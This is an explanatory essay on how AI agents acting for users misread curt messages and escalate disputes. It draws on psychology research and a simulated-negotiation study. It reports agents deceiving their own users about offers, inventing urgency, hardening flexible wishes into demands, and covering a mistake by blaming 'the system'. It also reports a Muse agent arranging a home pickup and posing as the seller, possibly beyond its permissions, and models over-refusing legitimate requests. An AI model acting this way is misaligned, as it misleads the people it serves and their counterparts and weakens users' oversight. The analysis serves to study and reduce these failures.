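# Why AI agents acting for users escalate conflicts, and how misreadings can be caught early

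## What happens when an agent writes for someone else

An AI agent is a system built on a large language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. It can communicate on behalf of a person, the user, for example by emailing a landlord, phoning a cable company or haggling with a buyer. The counterpart is the person or agent it communicates with. The user's mandate is what the user has authorised the agent to say, offer, accept or threaten. Research papers often call the user the "principal" and the counterpart the "counterparty". An agent that mistakes a curt reply for a hostile one and responds with hostility can start a quarrel that the user didn't choose but will have to deal with.

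These products reached a mass public in 2026. Meta's launch announcement for its personal agent, *Introducing Muse* (2026), says the agent sends email, tries to lower bills and negotiates for people. Meta says more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent in its first month and a half, according to NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026). On 17 November, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that Google's equivalent, Tasks in Gemini, was now free in six countries. *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) reported the same day that it can phone businesses for a user, schedule appointments and make purchases. Pine AI, a smaller company, specialises in disputes, and its agent argues by phone over bills, subscriptions and complaints.

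An agent has more control over an exchange when it writes for a user than when it advises them. NPR followed Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston who used Muse for both. After a shop refused to refund the difference on shirts that had since gone on sale, Muse suggested wording to request a one-time courtesy exception. Lindsey, who had read the refusal and decided what to send, made the request himself and got $54.11 back. Later he had Muse phone two companies to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another. Lindsey was not on those calls, so Muse interpreted what the companies said and chose how to answer.

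### Two channels

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, describe the arrangement as two conversations running in parallel. In one, the user briefs the agent, sends follow-ups, asks how things are going and receives results. In the other, the agent deals with the counterpart, who never sees the briefing and may want something quite different from what the user wants. (Li works at Pine AI, so the company has a commercial stake in the problem, though the description holds for any product of the type.)

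Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, built the same structure into an experiment of 11,200 simulated negotiations. The user knows their own preferences and sees their private exchange with their agent, but cannot see the negotiation between the two agents. The opposing agent sees only the negotiation. Only the user's agent sees both exchanges. It consults the user before the first move. On each later turn, it may make a proposal, ask the user a question or accept the current offer, but an acceptance counts only if the user consents.

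The user learns what the counterpart wrote through the agent's account of it. If the agent has misread a message, its question to the user will probably repeat the misreading, and the user will approve a sharp reply to something the counterpart didn't mean. The account can also be false. In one of the negotiations, an agent told its user that the other side was offering $52 when the offer was $48. Pan and colleagues found misconduct by agents toward their own users in 14.3% of games, including false reports, claims to have done things the agent had not done, and invented urgency. The users in those games were language models. Human users can often check what an agent did (Meta, for example, promises a complete audit trail of everything Muse has done), but people delegate correspondence largely to avoid reading it.

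The agent may also be unaware of things the user knows. The user may have spoken to the counterpart by phone, or agreed on something in person, and not thought to tell the agent. The counterpart will assume that whoever writes in the user's name knows about it.

In a sale in Toronto in September 2026, an AI agent misinformed the buyer and left the seller unaware of what it was doing. Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer, had let Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address, arranged a pickup and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, all without Robb's knowledge. Robb was out. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left with nothing, according to *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace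 Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026).

From the buyer's perspective, the seller had given an address, claimed to be at home and then not come to the door. The buyer reasonably but wrongly concluded from this, rather than from a hostile message, that the seller was acting in bad faith. Robb told Sataua that the agent was "almost like teasing the guy". The two men eventually made amends, which took some work from the seller, who had not known about the visit.

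The case also depends on what Muse was authorized to do. EconoTimes reported that Robb had a standing setting that allowed Muse to reply on Marketplace, but that he expected to be asked for further approval before anyone came to his home. When *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) covered the case in late September, Meta was still investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authority it already had. Either would be a problem, because a general permission to reply doesn't specify whether a reply may contain an address or a threat.

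The usual safeguard is the check-back, in which the agent asks its own user a question before it acts. Designs differ a good deal in how much they rely on it. Meta says Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email, and users decide whether it may only read their mail or also send it. In *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, Keverenge (2026) noted at the launch of OpenAI's Dots that these agents, which keep working while the user is away, also ask for approval before sensitive actions.

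In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. After interviewing each employee once for under ten minutes, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without consulting anyone or seeking approval. Participants were broadly satisfied, although one found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic said it did not think agents should operate this way in the real world. The participants were colleagues trading cheap goods in good humour, so they had little to argue about. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when agents don't check back with their users and the other party becomes curt.

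### Facts, tone and intent

A misreading is a wrong conclusion about a message, and the conclusion can concern its facts, its tone or its sender's intent.

Factual errors are the easiest to catch because readers can usually check them against the text. In one negotiation that Pan and colleagues recorded, the counterpart raised an offer from $10,800 to $11,000, and the agent replied that the offer had gone up by $1,000. Even when an error is this easy to see, the counterpart may wonder whether it was deliberate.

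Tone is how a message sounds, such as warm, rushed, irritated or cold. It is much harder to determine from the text. "Noted." may be a snub from one person but ordinary from another who answers every email that way, and an agent dealing with a stranger has no earlier emails to compare it with.

Intent is what the sender is trying to achieve, and it is even harder to infer from the words. Tone may not reveal it either, since a clerk can be rude when about to pay or polite after stalling for a month. An agent can therefore detect irritation correctly but wrongly conclude that the sender is refusing to cooperate.

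An agent can also read a message correctly and still answer harshly. Sometimes the user asked it to. In Anthropic's experiment, one participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", and an agent that follows this instruction hasn't misread anything. Aggressive instructions did not help much. Sellers with them got roughly $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set beforehand, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. In other cases the harshness is harder to trace to an instruction, as when an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code for the matplotlib software library.

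An agent that misreads its counterpart and an agent that sees threats as good bargaining can send the same email, but they need different fixes. Better information about the counterpart should help the first agent but won't help the second, which already understands the counterpart well. Testers can tell the two apart by attaching a friendly explanation to the same curt message. If the agent still sends a threat, misreading was probably not the problem.

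Escalation means making a dispute harder to settle by using harsher language, demanding more, making threats or bringing in outside authorities. An agent can be firm without escalating, for example by repeating a justified claim and asking for a date. Copying in a regulator on the second email would be an escalation.

Common tests of agents can miss needless escalation. Li and Shi's benchmark sorts failures into six categories, including leaking the user's secrets, giving way under pressure, signalling that the user is desperate, and refusing the user's own legitimate requests. Nine of the 13 models they tested did harm in fewer than a fifth of trials, while the three worst did harm in more than half, almost always by refusing too much. None of the six categories covers an agent that keeps every secret, concedes nothing and picks a needless fight, so a good score is little evidence that an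 agent avoids such fights.

Two more terms come from the study of human conversation. Grounding is what two parties do to establish that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose, as when someone writing down a phone number reads it back. Repair is how people point out and fix a problem of hearing, speaking or understanding, and it can begin with a question such as "Sorry, which invoice do you mean?" An agent can do either with the counterpart or with its user. If it does not know what a phrase in a letter refers to, it can ask either of them, and they may well know different things.

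### The deposit: an invented example

In an invented case, a tenant moved out of a flat 40 days ago. The lease gives the letting office 30 days to return the deposit of 1,200 euros, but the money has not come. The tenant asks an AI agent to recover it and to be firm but civil, because the next landlord will want a reference from this office. The agent may ask for the money, send documents and propose dates, but it must check with the tenant before it accepts a deduction or threatens legal action.

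The agent writes on day 32 and again on day 36, and receives nothing except an automatic acknowledgement. It writes a third time on day 40. That afternoon someone at the office replies:

"As I said, this is being handled. Please stop sending these."

The thread contains no earlier statement from this person. There may never have been one, or the office may have phoned the tenant last week and the tenant did not pass it on.

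On the hostile reading, the office is stalling. "Being handled" is a stock phrase, "As I said" is untrue, and the request to stop is an attempt to make the tenant give up. An agent that reads the message this way may respond with a formal demand with a deadline, a threat of court and a complaint to whoever supervises letting offices. If the office is stalling, that reply does the tenant little harm and may speed things up. If it is not, a clerk who was about to release the money may instead pass the file to a manager or a lawyer, delaying the payment while they review it. The tenant's reference is then also in doubt, and the tenant has to carry out or withdraw a threat they never authorised.

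A harmless reading is that the office has approved the payment and told the tenant so by phone, and the clerk wants the emails to stop because each one opens another ticket that somebody has to close. The natural reply is then a line of thanks and no further emails. If that reading is wrong, the tenant might wait another two weeks with no payment and no date to hold the office to, but would still have a claim unless a legal deadline is close.

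The clerk may also have done their part and be waiting for the landlord to sign off the inspection of the flat. In that case "being handled" is true, but the tenant still doesn't know when the matter will be finished. The clerk's sharp tone is then a reaction to the third email in nine days and has nothing to do with whether the tenant is owed the money. The fitting reply is a single question about which step is outstanding and when the office expects to finish it. This means sending another message to someone who has just asked for none, which may lose the tenant a little goodwill. If the office was stalling all along, it would also gain a few days.

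The clerk is annoyed in all three versions, so an agent that detects the annoyance still knows almost nothing about whether the money is coming. "As I said" is a better clue because it implies earlier contact, which the tenant could confirm or deny in a few seconds if the agent asked whether the office had been in touch.

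## How a written message is misread as hostile

People talking face to face get much of a remark's meaning from tone of voice and facial expression. Tone separates a joke from a complaint, and a smile or a tired look shows how to take a blunt answer. A speaker who sees the listener flinch can also explain at once. An email contains little besides the words and a timestamp. The clerk in the deposit example may only have been rushed when typing "Please stop sending these" between two phone calls, but neither the tenant nor the agent could tell.

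Readers guess the tone of a written message from what they know of the sender, what they expected to hear and their own mood. Very short messages leave the most to guess. *"I get u". People correctly interpret the tone of text messages and emails* (Pollmann and Roos, 2025) cites an exchange in which one person texted "K.", the other asked whether they were mad, and the only evidence of anger was the "K." itself. Emoji replace some of the missing cues. *You're Joking*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes work by the psychologists Thompson and Filik suggesting that emoticons may mark sarcasm more efficiently than extra words do. But emoji are rare in the correspondence that agents handle. In Pollmann and Roos's samples, 28% of text messages between friends contained an emoji, compared with 7.8% of emails from work or school.

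### Senders expect to be understood

The best-known experiments on tone in email are in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005). In one of the five, students sent a partner short statements on everyday topics, some serious and some sarcastic, by email or as a voice recording. The partner had to say which were which. Senders in both groups expected their partners to get about 78% right. Partners who heard a recording got roughly three quarters right, while those who read an email got 56%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

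So the senders did not adjust their expectations for the loss of their voice. Kruger and colleagues attribute this to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective when judging someone else's. A person typing a sarcastic line hears it as sarcastic and struggles to imagine a reader who does not. In another of their experiments, people emailed five jokes to a stranger and badly overestimated how funny the stranger would find them.

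*Overconfidence at the Keyboard* (Riordan and Trichtinger, 2017) is the closest thing to a replication. In its three experiments, writers and readers of emails were both highly confident about the emotion in them, more so than their accuracy justified. Wording and typographical habits did little to predict when a reader would identify the emotion correctly. Knowing the other person may also help less than people think. Pollmann and Roos cite several studies, including Kruger's, in which friends believed they communicated better than strangers but did not.

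These experiments show that readers miss the intended tone, but not that they read too much hostility into it. A reader who takes a sarcastic compliment at face value, for example, has read it too charitably. Sarcasm is also a hard case, because the writer means the opposite of the literal words. The main lesson for the deposit dispute is that the clerk probably has no idea how cold the message sounds and so sees no reason to add an explanation.

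### Do readers lean towards the negative?

Byron (2008), in *Carrying too heavy a load?*, argued that recipients of work emails often read them as more neutral or more negative than the sender intended. In *You aren't as good at writing emails as you think you are*, Butcher draws on an interview with Byron to explain that positive emails come across as neutral and neutral ones as negative. A common cause is that people concentrate on the task and leave out the pleasantries, which a reader can take for rudeness. Byron's paper offers propositions drawn from earlier literature and has no new data, although it is often quoted as though it had measured this effect. The blog post *The not-so-big story on email* (2007) pointed out the lack of new data when the first press reports appeared.

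The Conversation's *It's all too easy to be offended by an innocent work email* describes a study in which 276 adults in Australia and New Zealand each supplied a real work email that had struck them as negative. Outside observers then rated the same emails without knowing the background. On a seven-point scale of negativity, the recipients' average rating was 5.09 and the observers' was 4.5. About half of the emails contained an accusation, a threat, a curt command or something similar. The number of such features correlated strongly with the observers' ratings (0.71) but much less with the recipients' (0.33), so obvious hostility explained only part of what the recipients felt.

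Many of the 45 emails with the widest gaps could be read in more than one way. One recipient took "Just wondering why no update has been received" as an insinuation of blame. Others treated a bare instruction as an attack. In their explanations, recipients rarely wrote "maybe" or "might", and in 14 cases they took the email as an example of something they already believed about the sender or the sender's group, such as that the Dutch are demanding. The gap was about twice as wide for recipients who ranked below the sender as for those who ranked above. A tenant who needs both a deposit and a reference from a letting office is in a similar position to the lower-ranked recipients.

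The observers were not necessarily right, though. One email told all staff to work at least two Sundays a month, which looks harmless, but the manager knew that this recipient went to church on Sundays. Part of the gap between recipients and observers therefore came from knowledge the observers lacked. The study does not show how large that part was, because nobody asked the senders what they had meant.

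Pollmann and Roos asked senders as well as recipients. In their first study, people chose a friend's reply to an invitation and rated how positive it had seemed on a nine-point scale, and the friend rated how positive it was meant to be. The second study did the same with emails from colleagues, supervisors, teachers and students. On average, the two ratings were nearly equal. For 171 text messages, the intended rating was 7.39 and the perceived rating 7.25. For 61 emails, they were 6.92 and 7.07, so recipients, if anything, read the emails as slightly more positive than intended. Pollmann and Roos could rule out an average difference of more than half a point in either direction. The closeness of the ratings did not depend on the emoji, the reader's age or gender, or how close the two people were.

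This is good evidence against a general negative lean in everyday messages. It is weaker evidence that people read individual messages well, despite the paper's title. Sender and recipient ratings correlated at only 0.33 for texts and 0.38 for emails. From the reported figures, the difference between what one sender meant and what one recipient saw had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for texts and 1.6 for emails. Errors in the two directions cancelled out in the average, and an agent handling a single dispute doesn't get the benefit of that. (Nearly all the messages were positive, which leaves little variation for a correlation to pick up, so the true agreement across friendly and unfriendly messages may be higher.)

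The sample also leaned towards people on good terms. Each participant chose the message and then had to ask its sender to fill in a survey, which few would do in the middle of a quarrel. Recipients' ratings averaged 6.62 across all 361 emails, but 7.07 for the 61 whose senders responded. Pollmann and Roos say that serious or negative topics may produce more misreading.

Readers can also make the opposite error when a message carries threatening news. In an experiment by Holtgraves, readers found potentially face-threatening texts more positive than the senders had intended, apparently because the senders had softened them too much. I would not infer a general rule in either direction from this evidence.

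A dispute between strangers resembles the emails in the Australian and New Zealand study more than it resembles a friend's answer to an invitation, so it is more plausible that readers in such a dispute lean toward a negative reading, though this is still unproven.

### Hostile attribution

Psychologists call it hostile attribution when someone blames an ambiguous act on ill will even though a harmless explanation also fits. They usually study it with short stories. For instance, a child hears that another child knocked over their drink, but not whether it was an accident, and then says why it happened and what they would do next.

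The largest comparison across cultures followed 1,299 children in nine countries for four years and gave each of them ten such stories. Children who saw hostile intent were more likely to say they would retaliate, and differences in how readily groups saw it helped explain why some were more chronically aggressive than others. The evidence in adults is thinner. *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases* (Puzzo, Hamid-Saifullah and colleagues, 2026) tested 67 people from a non-clinical sample. Those who interpreted ambiguous situations as hostile reported more aggression and antisocial behaviour in their own lives. Aggression when provoked in the laboratory, however, was associated with attention to angry faces.

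Earlier provocation can change how someone reads a later event. In *Effects of anger and trigger identity on triggered displaced aggression*, experimenters angered some college students but not others, then exposed some in each group to a triggering event. Hostile attribution averaged 9.77 for students who experienced neither, 10.76 with the trigger alone, 11.44 with the provocation alone and 21.10 with both. Aggression was around 2 in the first three groups and 4.20 in the last. The groups had only 18 to 26 members, but the difference is very large.

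A tenant who receives the clerk's reply ten days past the deadline is in a similar position to the students who experienced both. An agent has no comparable anger for an experimenter to induce. But when it interprets the clerk's reply to the tenant's third email, it also has the tenant's account of the delay and the two unanswered emails, which could bias its interpretation. The results from students can't settle whether this happens, so it needs to be tested in experiments on models.

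### What one curt reply is worth

Some suspicion of a curt reply is reasonable, since a few counterparts are acting in bad faith. Under Bayes' rule, the right amount depends on how common bad faith is among counterparts overall and how much more likely people acting in bad faith are to reply curtly than everyone else.

Suppose that 10% of letting offices in this situation mean to keep the money without good reason. Suppose also that 60% of those offices would send a curt reply, and 20% of the rest would. These numbers are invented. Among 100 offices, 10 are acting in bad faith and 6 of them reply curtly. Of the other 90, 18 reply curtly. The agent that receives a curt reply is therefore dealing with one of 24 offices, of which 6 are acting in bad faith:

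P(bad faith | curt reply) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

The curt reply has raised the probability that the office is dishonest from 10% to 25%, so an agent that now treats the office as dishonest will be wrong three times in four. Most curt replies still come from honest offices, because there are so many more of them. This is easy to miss when reasoning only from the fact that most dishonest offices are curt.

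The agent's conclusion depends heavily on its starting belief. If it began at 40%, the same reply raises that belief to 0.24 / 0.36, or 67%. Two agents can therefore agree on how curt the same two sentences are and still reach opposite conclusions about the office. A late payment is a legitimate reason to start at 40%, but an angry user calling the office crooks may not be.

Odds make repeated evidence easier to follow. A 10% chance that an office is acting in bad faith is odds of 1 to 9. An office in bad faith is three times as likely to send a curt reply as one in good faith (60% against 20%), so a curt reply triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If a second curt reply were independent of the first, it would triple them again to 9 to 9, or 50%.

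But the two replies are not independent if the same busy person wrote both. The 20% figure was for an honest office the agent knew nothing about. If a clerk who has sent one curt reply is honest, they probably write curtly or are having a bad week, and either would make another curt reply likely. Suppose 60% of honest clerks who have been curt once will be curt again, compared with 75% of dishonest ones. The second reply then multiplies the odds of dishonesty by only 75/60, or 1.25, which raises the probability from 25% to 29%.

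If the agent answered the first reply with a threat, a sharp second reply is even weaker evidence of dishonesty, because most people respond sharply to a threat whether or not they intend to pay. If, to use invented figures, 80% of honest clerks and 88% of dishonest ones would respond sharply, the multiplier is 1.1 and the probability of dishonesty reaches 27%. A sharp reply could even be slight evidence of honesty, since a practised staller may stay polite to keep the tenant quiet, while an honest clerk resents the accusation.

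| What the agent has received | Chance of bad faith, starting at 10% | Starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| One curt reply | 25% | 67% |
| A second, if it were independent | 50% | 86% |
| A second from the same busy person | 29% | 71% |
| A second provoked by the agent's own threat | 27% | 69% |

An agent that gives every sharp message full weight will therefore become far too sure, and fastest in exchanges it has made worse. The same correction applies to the first reply in the deposit case, which came after three emails in nine days. If that many emails would get a curt answer from 40% of honest offices, the reply multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the probability only from 10% to 14%.

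Facts about the case can be much stronger evidence than tone. Suppose the tenant confirms that the office phoned last week to say the payment was approved, and that such a call is five times as likely from an honest office as from a dishonest one, even among offices that write curtly. The odds that the office is dishonest, which were 1 to 3 after the first curt reply, fall to 1 to 15. That is a probability of about 6%, lower than before the clerk wrote anything.

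### How language models read tone and intent

No published study appears to measure whether current language models lean towards hostile or charitable readings of ambiguous emails. To measure this, researchers would need messages whose senders had said what they meant. They would then have to count how often a model wrongly identified ill will and how often it missed real ill will. Two papers from 2025 address related topics but measure other things.

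*Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) concerns a standard test of hostile attribution in adults. People taking the test explain unpleasant events with unclear causes and say how they would respond. Scoring the written answers by hand is slow, so the researchers fine-tuned language models on human raters' scores, and the models' scores on other answers agreed well with the raters'. A model can therefore recognise a hostile attribution in a person's writing, but this is little evidence of whether it would make one itself.

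If researchers gave the questionnaire to models directly, a good score would be hard to interpret, because the test is well known and a model may have learned which answers psychologists consider healthy. Researchers would learn more by putting the ambiguous event inside an ordinary task, with a user's briefing and a thread of earlier emails, and seeing what the agent concludes.

The other paper, *Talent or Luck?* (2025), tests whether models attribute success and failure to the person, through effort or ability, or to circumstances such as luck and the difficulty of the task, and whether the answer changes with the person's demographic group. Someone reading a curt email can likewise blame the clerk's character or workload. A model that favours personal explanations for some groups might also judge their emails more harshly, but blaming someone for a failed exam is not the same as suspecting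 them of malice.

If outside annotators supply the correct answers for a test of sarcasm or indirect requests, a model can score well by agreeing with observers. But human studies show that observers and recipients can differ considerably about the same email, and only the sender knows what they meant. A stronger model may make better use of the thread, but it can't learn about an earlier phone call from a two-sentence message that doesn't mention it. In Kruger and colleagues' experiment, the readers were native users of email with ordinary social skills, and they still did little better than chance when they had only the words to judge tone by.

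Cultures also differ in how directly people write. A bare "Send the form by Friday" is ordinary in some workplaces and brusque in others, and a model that learned politeness norms mostly from one of them could misjudge people from the rest. A reader used to blunt refusals may also make the opposite mistake and take "we will consider it" as encouragement when the writer meant no. No published test seems to compare models' readings of such messages with what writers from different cultures say they meant. Pollmann and Roos's method would work for this if a model's rating were added to those of the sender and the recipient.

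Calibration matters as much as accuracy when an agent decides how to reply. A reader is well calibrated if about a quarter of the messages it gives a 25% chance of bad faith were sent in bad faith. If an agent tells its user that the office is almost certainly stalling, when the evidence supports only a 25% chance, the user has no reason to hesitate. Calibration is hard to measure because someone acting in bad faith may not admit it. Researchers could partly check the agent's estimates against what happened next, such as whether the office paid without further pressure, provided the agent's own reply had not changed the outcome. There appear to be no published results on calibration for emails in a dispute either.

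Other kinds of evidence can't fill these gaps. The agents that misread deliveries in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, were wrong about facts rather than intentions, and software can predict whether a thread will turn hostile without identifying what anyone intended. Models could plausibly lean either way when judging intent. Developers train them to be agreeable, which could make them charitable, while a user's angry briefing could make them suspicious. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving a model the clerk's reply with a neutral briefing and then with an angry one, and asking each time for the probability that the office means to pay.

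## Why representing a user hardens an agent's position

An agent that reads the clerk's reply correctly may still answer it more stiffly than the tenant would have, because it is writing for someone else. Since the 1960s, psychologists have usually found that people bargain harder for others than for themselves. The exceptions matter to anyone who writes an agent's instructions.

### People who bargain for others

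A union official has to satisfy the employer, who must agree to any deal, and the members, who will judge it afterwards. Researchers call negotiators accountable when they must justify their actions to the people they represent and can expect those people to evaluate or reward them. Gelfand and Realo (1999), in *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations*, reviewed two decades of experiments on accountability, including one by Klimoski and Ash (1974). In these experiments, accountable negotiators were more reluctant to make concessions, used more contentious tactics, such as threats and declarations that a position was final, and had more trouble reaching agreement.

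Much of this toughness seems to come from representatives' guesses about what the people they represent want. In an experiment by Gruder, representatives thought those people cared far more about winning than they themselves did. Benton and Druckman (1973) gave some representatives cooperative instructions, some competitive instructions and some none. Those with no instructions set competitive goals and rejected offers much as those with competitive instructions did. A user who tells an agent what to get but not how to behave leaves a similar gap, though these experiments can't show whether a language model fills it the same way.

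Representing a group has a modest average effect on how much negotiators yield. Druckman's *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (1993) combined more than 70 published experiments on eight influences. Representing a group had a correlation of 0.24 with yielding less, which ranked seventh. Having a competitive rather than cooperative outlook and preparing a strategy beforehand rather than studying the issues each had a correlation of 0.39. If agents resemble people here, the contents of a brief matter more than the fact of acting for someone. A brief that explains what the user needs and what has happened so far is closer to studying the issues, while a list of demands is closer to preparing a strategy.

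Representation made the most difference when teammates watched the bargaining or when the negotiator answered to a superior. In one experiment, however, Ben-Yoav and Pruitt, whose 1984 papers include "A two-edged sword", found that people bargaining for themselves were more competitive than representatives. Druckman attributes this reversal to those representatives' cooperative orientation. Leaving that experiment out raises the average correlation from 0.24 to 0.30.

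A plausible explanation for both results is that accountable people do what they expect will win approval. Gelfand and Realo tested this with students in the United States and Estonia who differed in how much they valued group harmony over individual achievement. Accountability pushed the more individualist students towards competition and the more collectivist ones towards cooperation.

Later experiments suggest that a group does not always benefit from asking its negotiator to cooperate. Pairs of negotiators who both represented conciliatory groups earned more than pairs who both represented competitive groups, but when one of each met, the negotiator for the conciliatory group came away with less. Expecting to deal with the same person again did not consistently lead to more concessions. According to a review, *Negotiating as a Group Representative*, competitive voices within a group sway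 its representative more than conciliatory ones. An agent may similarly be swayed more by a user's three paragraphs on the office's bad behaviour than by a closing "but keep it friendly", although nobody appears to have tested this.

In one experiment, negotiators who had to justify how they bargained got better results than those who answered only for the outcome. O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, found that accountability made lone negotiators competitive, while team members shared the pressure and each felt little responsibility for the result. In *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, time pressure made people who bargained for themselves less competitive, but it had a different effect on those who had to answer to others.

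Representing others can also make people less honest. In one experiment, 173 people imagined negotiating over an advertising campaign, either for themselves or for their team. Those representing a team were more willing to make false promises, misrepresent facts and use similar tactics, even though nobody on the team had asked them to. Their willingness averaged 3.54 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.03 for those negotiating for themselves.

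In a follow-up, 171 students read messages that supposedly came from the four people they represented. Compared with students who had heard nothing about lying, those whose messages all objected to it were 1.17 points less willing to use such tactics, and those whose messages all tolerated it were 0.83 points more willing. Two more experiments found that encouraging a competitive approach produced about as much willingness to deceive as openly tolerating deceit. Neither experiment included a group with neutral messages, so they show that encouraging competition produces more willingness to deceive than calling for honesty does, but not whether it produces more than saying nothing.

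### The same negotiation with and without a user

Pan and colleagues tested whether AI agents change in a similar way. In half of their 11,200 negotiations, there was no user, and each agent bargained from a written statement of what its side valued. In the other half, one side had a user, played by the language model GPT-5.6 Terra, who gave the agent this information in conversation. The opposing agent always ran on the same model as the user's agent. The rules and the value of each possible deal were the same in both halves, so the comparison isolates the effect of having a user.

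The experiment tested eight models from four families in seven games. In some games, two sides haggled over the price of something such as a car or a bicycle. In another, they split $100. In two more, they divided items that each side valued differently, such as camping supplies.

Agents representing a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. (Payouts are scaled so that the highest average in each game is 100.) Almost all of the gain came from games in which one side's profit is the other's loss. Payouts rose by 35.8% in a game about the price of a single good and by 25.9% in the $100 split. In the two games with items to divide, where a trade can leave both sides better off, the changes of +1.0% and −0.7% were not statistically significant.

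The gain depended on what the user contributed. Pan and colleagues also tested a passive user, who answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", and a user who gave real instructions before the negotiation but only stock replies after that.

| Condition | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct toward the user | Runs with misconduct toward the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
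| No user | – | – | 2.6% |
| Passive user | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Instructions at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| User involved throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

When a user was fully involved, the agents opened with somewhat more extreme offers, although this varied a good deal between games. They made smaller concessions in six of the seven games, with an average reduction of about 0.37 standard deviations across all seven. They also held out longer, making 5.0 offers per negotiation compared with 2.9 without a user. The extreme openings probably helped, since the correlation between opening offer and payout was 0.39. Smaller concessions were more weakly correlated with payout, at 0.18.

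The change most relevant to disputes is preference hardening, in which an agent presents its user's flexible wish to the counterpart as a fixed condition. It occurred in 2.9% of runs without a user and 17.4% of runs with one. In one negotiation, the user called a figure a target and warned the agent not to turn it into a firm limit, but the agent told the counterpart it was "non-negotiable".

Suppose the tenant in the deposit case tells the agent, "I'd like the full 1,200 by Friday if possible," and the agent hardens this preference by writing that the tenant will accept nothing less than full payment by Friday. The office might have been about to offer 1,150 euros the following Tuesday, which the tenant would gladly have taken, but now it has reason to think the offer is pointless. If it makes the offer anyway, the tenant can accept only by backing down from a demand they never made, and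 the office learns that the agent's other conditions may not be firm either.

Even within the games, hardening had almost no correlation with payout (0.08). The games also left out some of its likely drawbacks. Each game ended with a deal or no deal, so no agent had to face a counterpart again who remembered being refused, as the tenant will when they need a reference from the landlord.

The sixfold rise may overstate how much the agents' behaviour changed, though. Without a user, an agent worked from a precise statement of what each outcome was worth, whereas a user who talks about targets and hopes gives an agent many more wishes to harden. Pan and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent had both a user and the precise statement, and misconduct stayed high. Counting the hardened preferences in that version would help to show how much of the rise comes from agents having more wishes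 to harden.

### Misconduct toward both sides

Pan and colleagues treat hardening as a possible bargaining tactic and count misconduct separately. Misconduct toward the counterpart roughly doubled, from 2.6% of runs to 5.5%. It covers false statements about the negotiation, offers on matters outside the agent's remit, and invented urgency, such as an agent's threat to turn to other buyers in a game that had none.

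Factual errors, such as misstating how far an offer had moved, rose from 1.7% to 3.6% and account for most of this doubling. They may come from the agent confusing the two conversations it has to follow at once, rather than from excessive loyalty to the user. Invented urgency, which looks more like partisanship, rose from 0.2% to 0.9%.

The 14.3% rate of misconduct toward users is an average over very different models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest of the Claude models in the experiment, misled its user in half of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. Without Haiku, the average is about 9% across the other seven models. Their average rate of misconduct toward counterparts rose from 2.5% to 4.4% when they had a user, though Terra's fell from 1.4% to 0.4%. A developer choosing a model should therefore look at that model's own figures.

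In a game about dividing books, hats and a ball, one agent's mistake nearly caused a quarrel. The counterpart offered the user two hats. The agent reported the offer as two hats and the ball, and the user approved it. The agent's private reasoning shows that it recognised the error when confirming the deal, but it told the user that "the system" was asking for a different allocation from the one it had negotiated. The user refused the "altered" deal and insisted on the original one, which the counterpart had never offered. A human user in that position could easily conclude that the other side had gone back on its word.

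Pressure from users can't be the whole cause, because misconduct also rose with the passive user, who never asked for anything. In one of those runs, the agent promised a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead and again blamed the system. In the human experiment with the imaginary team, people also became more willing to deceive without any encouragement. The resemblance is only partial, because people may worry about what those they represent think of them, whereas the simplest explanation for some of the agents' misconduct is that having a user gives an agent someone else to misinform. Pan and colleagues say that their experiments don't fully explain why the shifts occur.

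Negotiations with a user ran longer and so left more room for mistakes, but length accounted for only about a third of the rise in misconduct toward counterparts. In a follow-up with four of the models, letting the user read the whole negotiation did not reduce misconduct toward the user, which was 13.9%, compared with 13.4% when the user saw nothing. Removing the user's final approval cut the figure to 4.3%, probably because the agent then had one fewer occasion to describe a deal wrongly. But the approval is also the user's last chance to stop a bad deal, so this result does not justify removing it.

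The correlation between an agent's misconduct and its payout was close to zero in every category, so the agents did not earn their higher payouts by misleading people. A company that judges its agent only by the deals it makes would therefore miss the misconduct.

The experiment has limits that matter for disputes. Its users were all simulated and had exact preferences, whereas a real person may be vaguer, angrier or slower to reply. Its tasks were all two-party bargaining games in English, and none involved customer service or an argument about past events. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the misconduct. It agreed well with one researcher's labels, but that check covered only 20 negotiations, which is few for behaviour this rare. The results are good evidence that representing a user makes most of these agents take firmer positions. They provide little evidence about whether it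 makes them write angrier messages, because the researchers measured offers, claims and conditions but not rudeness.

### Hearing only one side

In a bargaining game, both sides know what the item is and disagree only about the terms. In a quarrel, they usually also disagree about what happened, and the agent hears about the events mainly from its own user.

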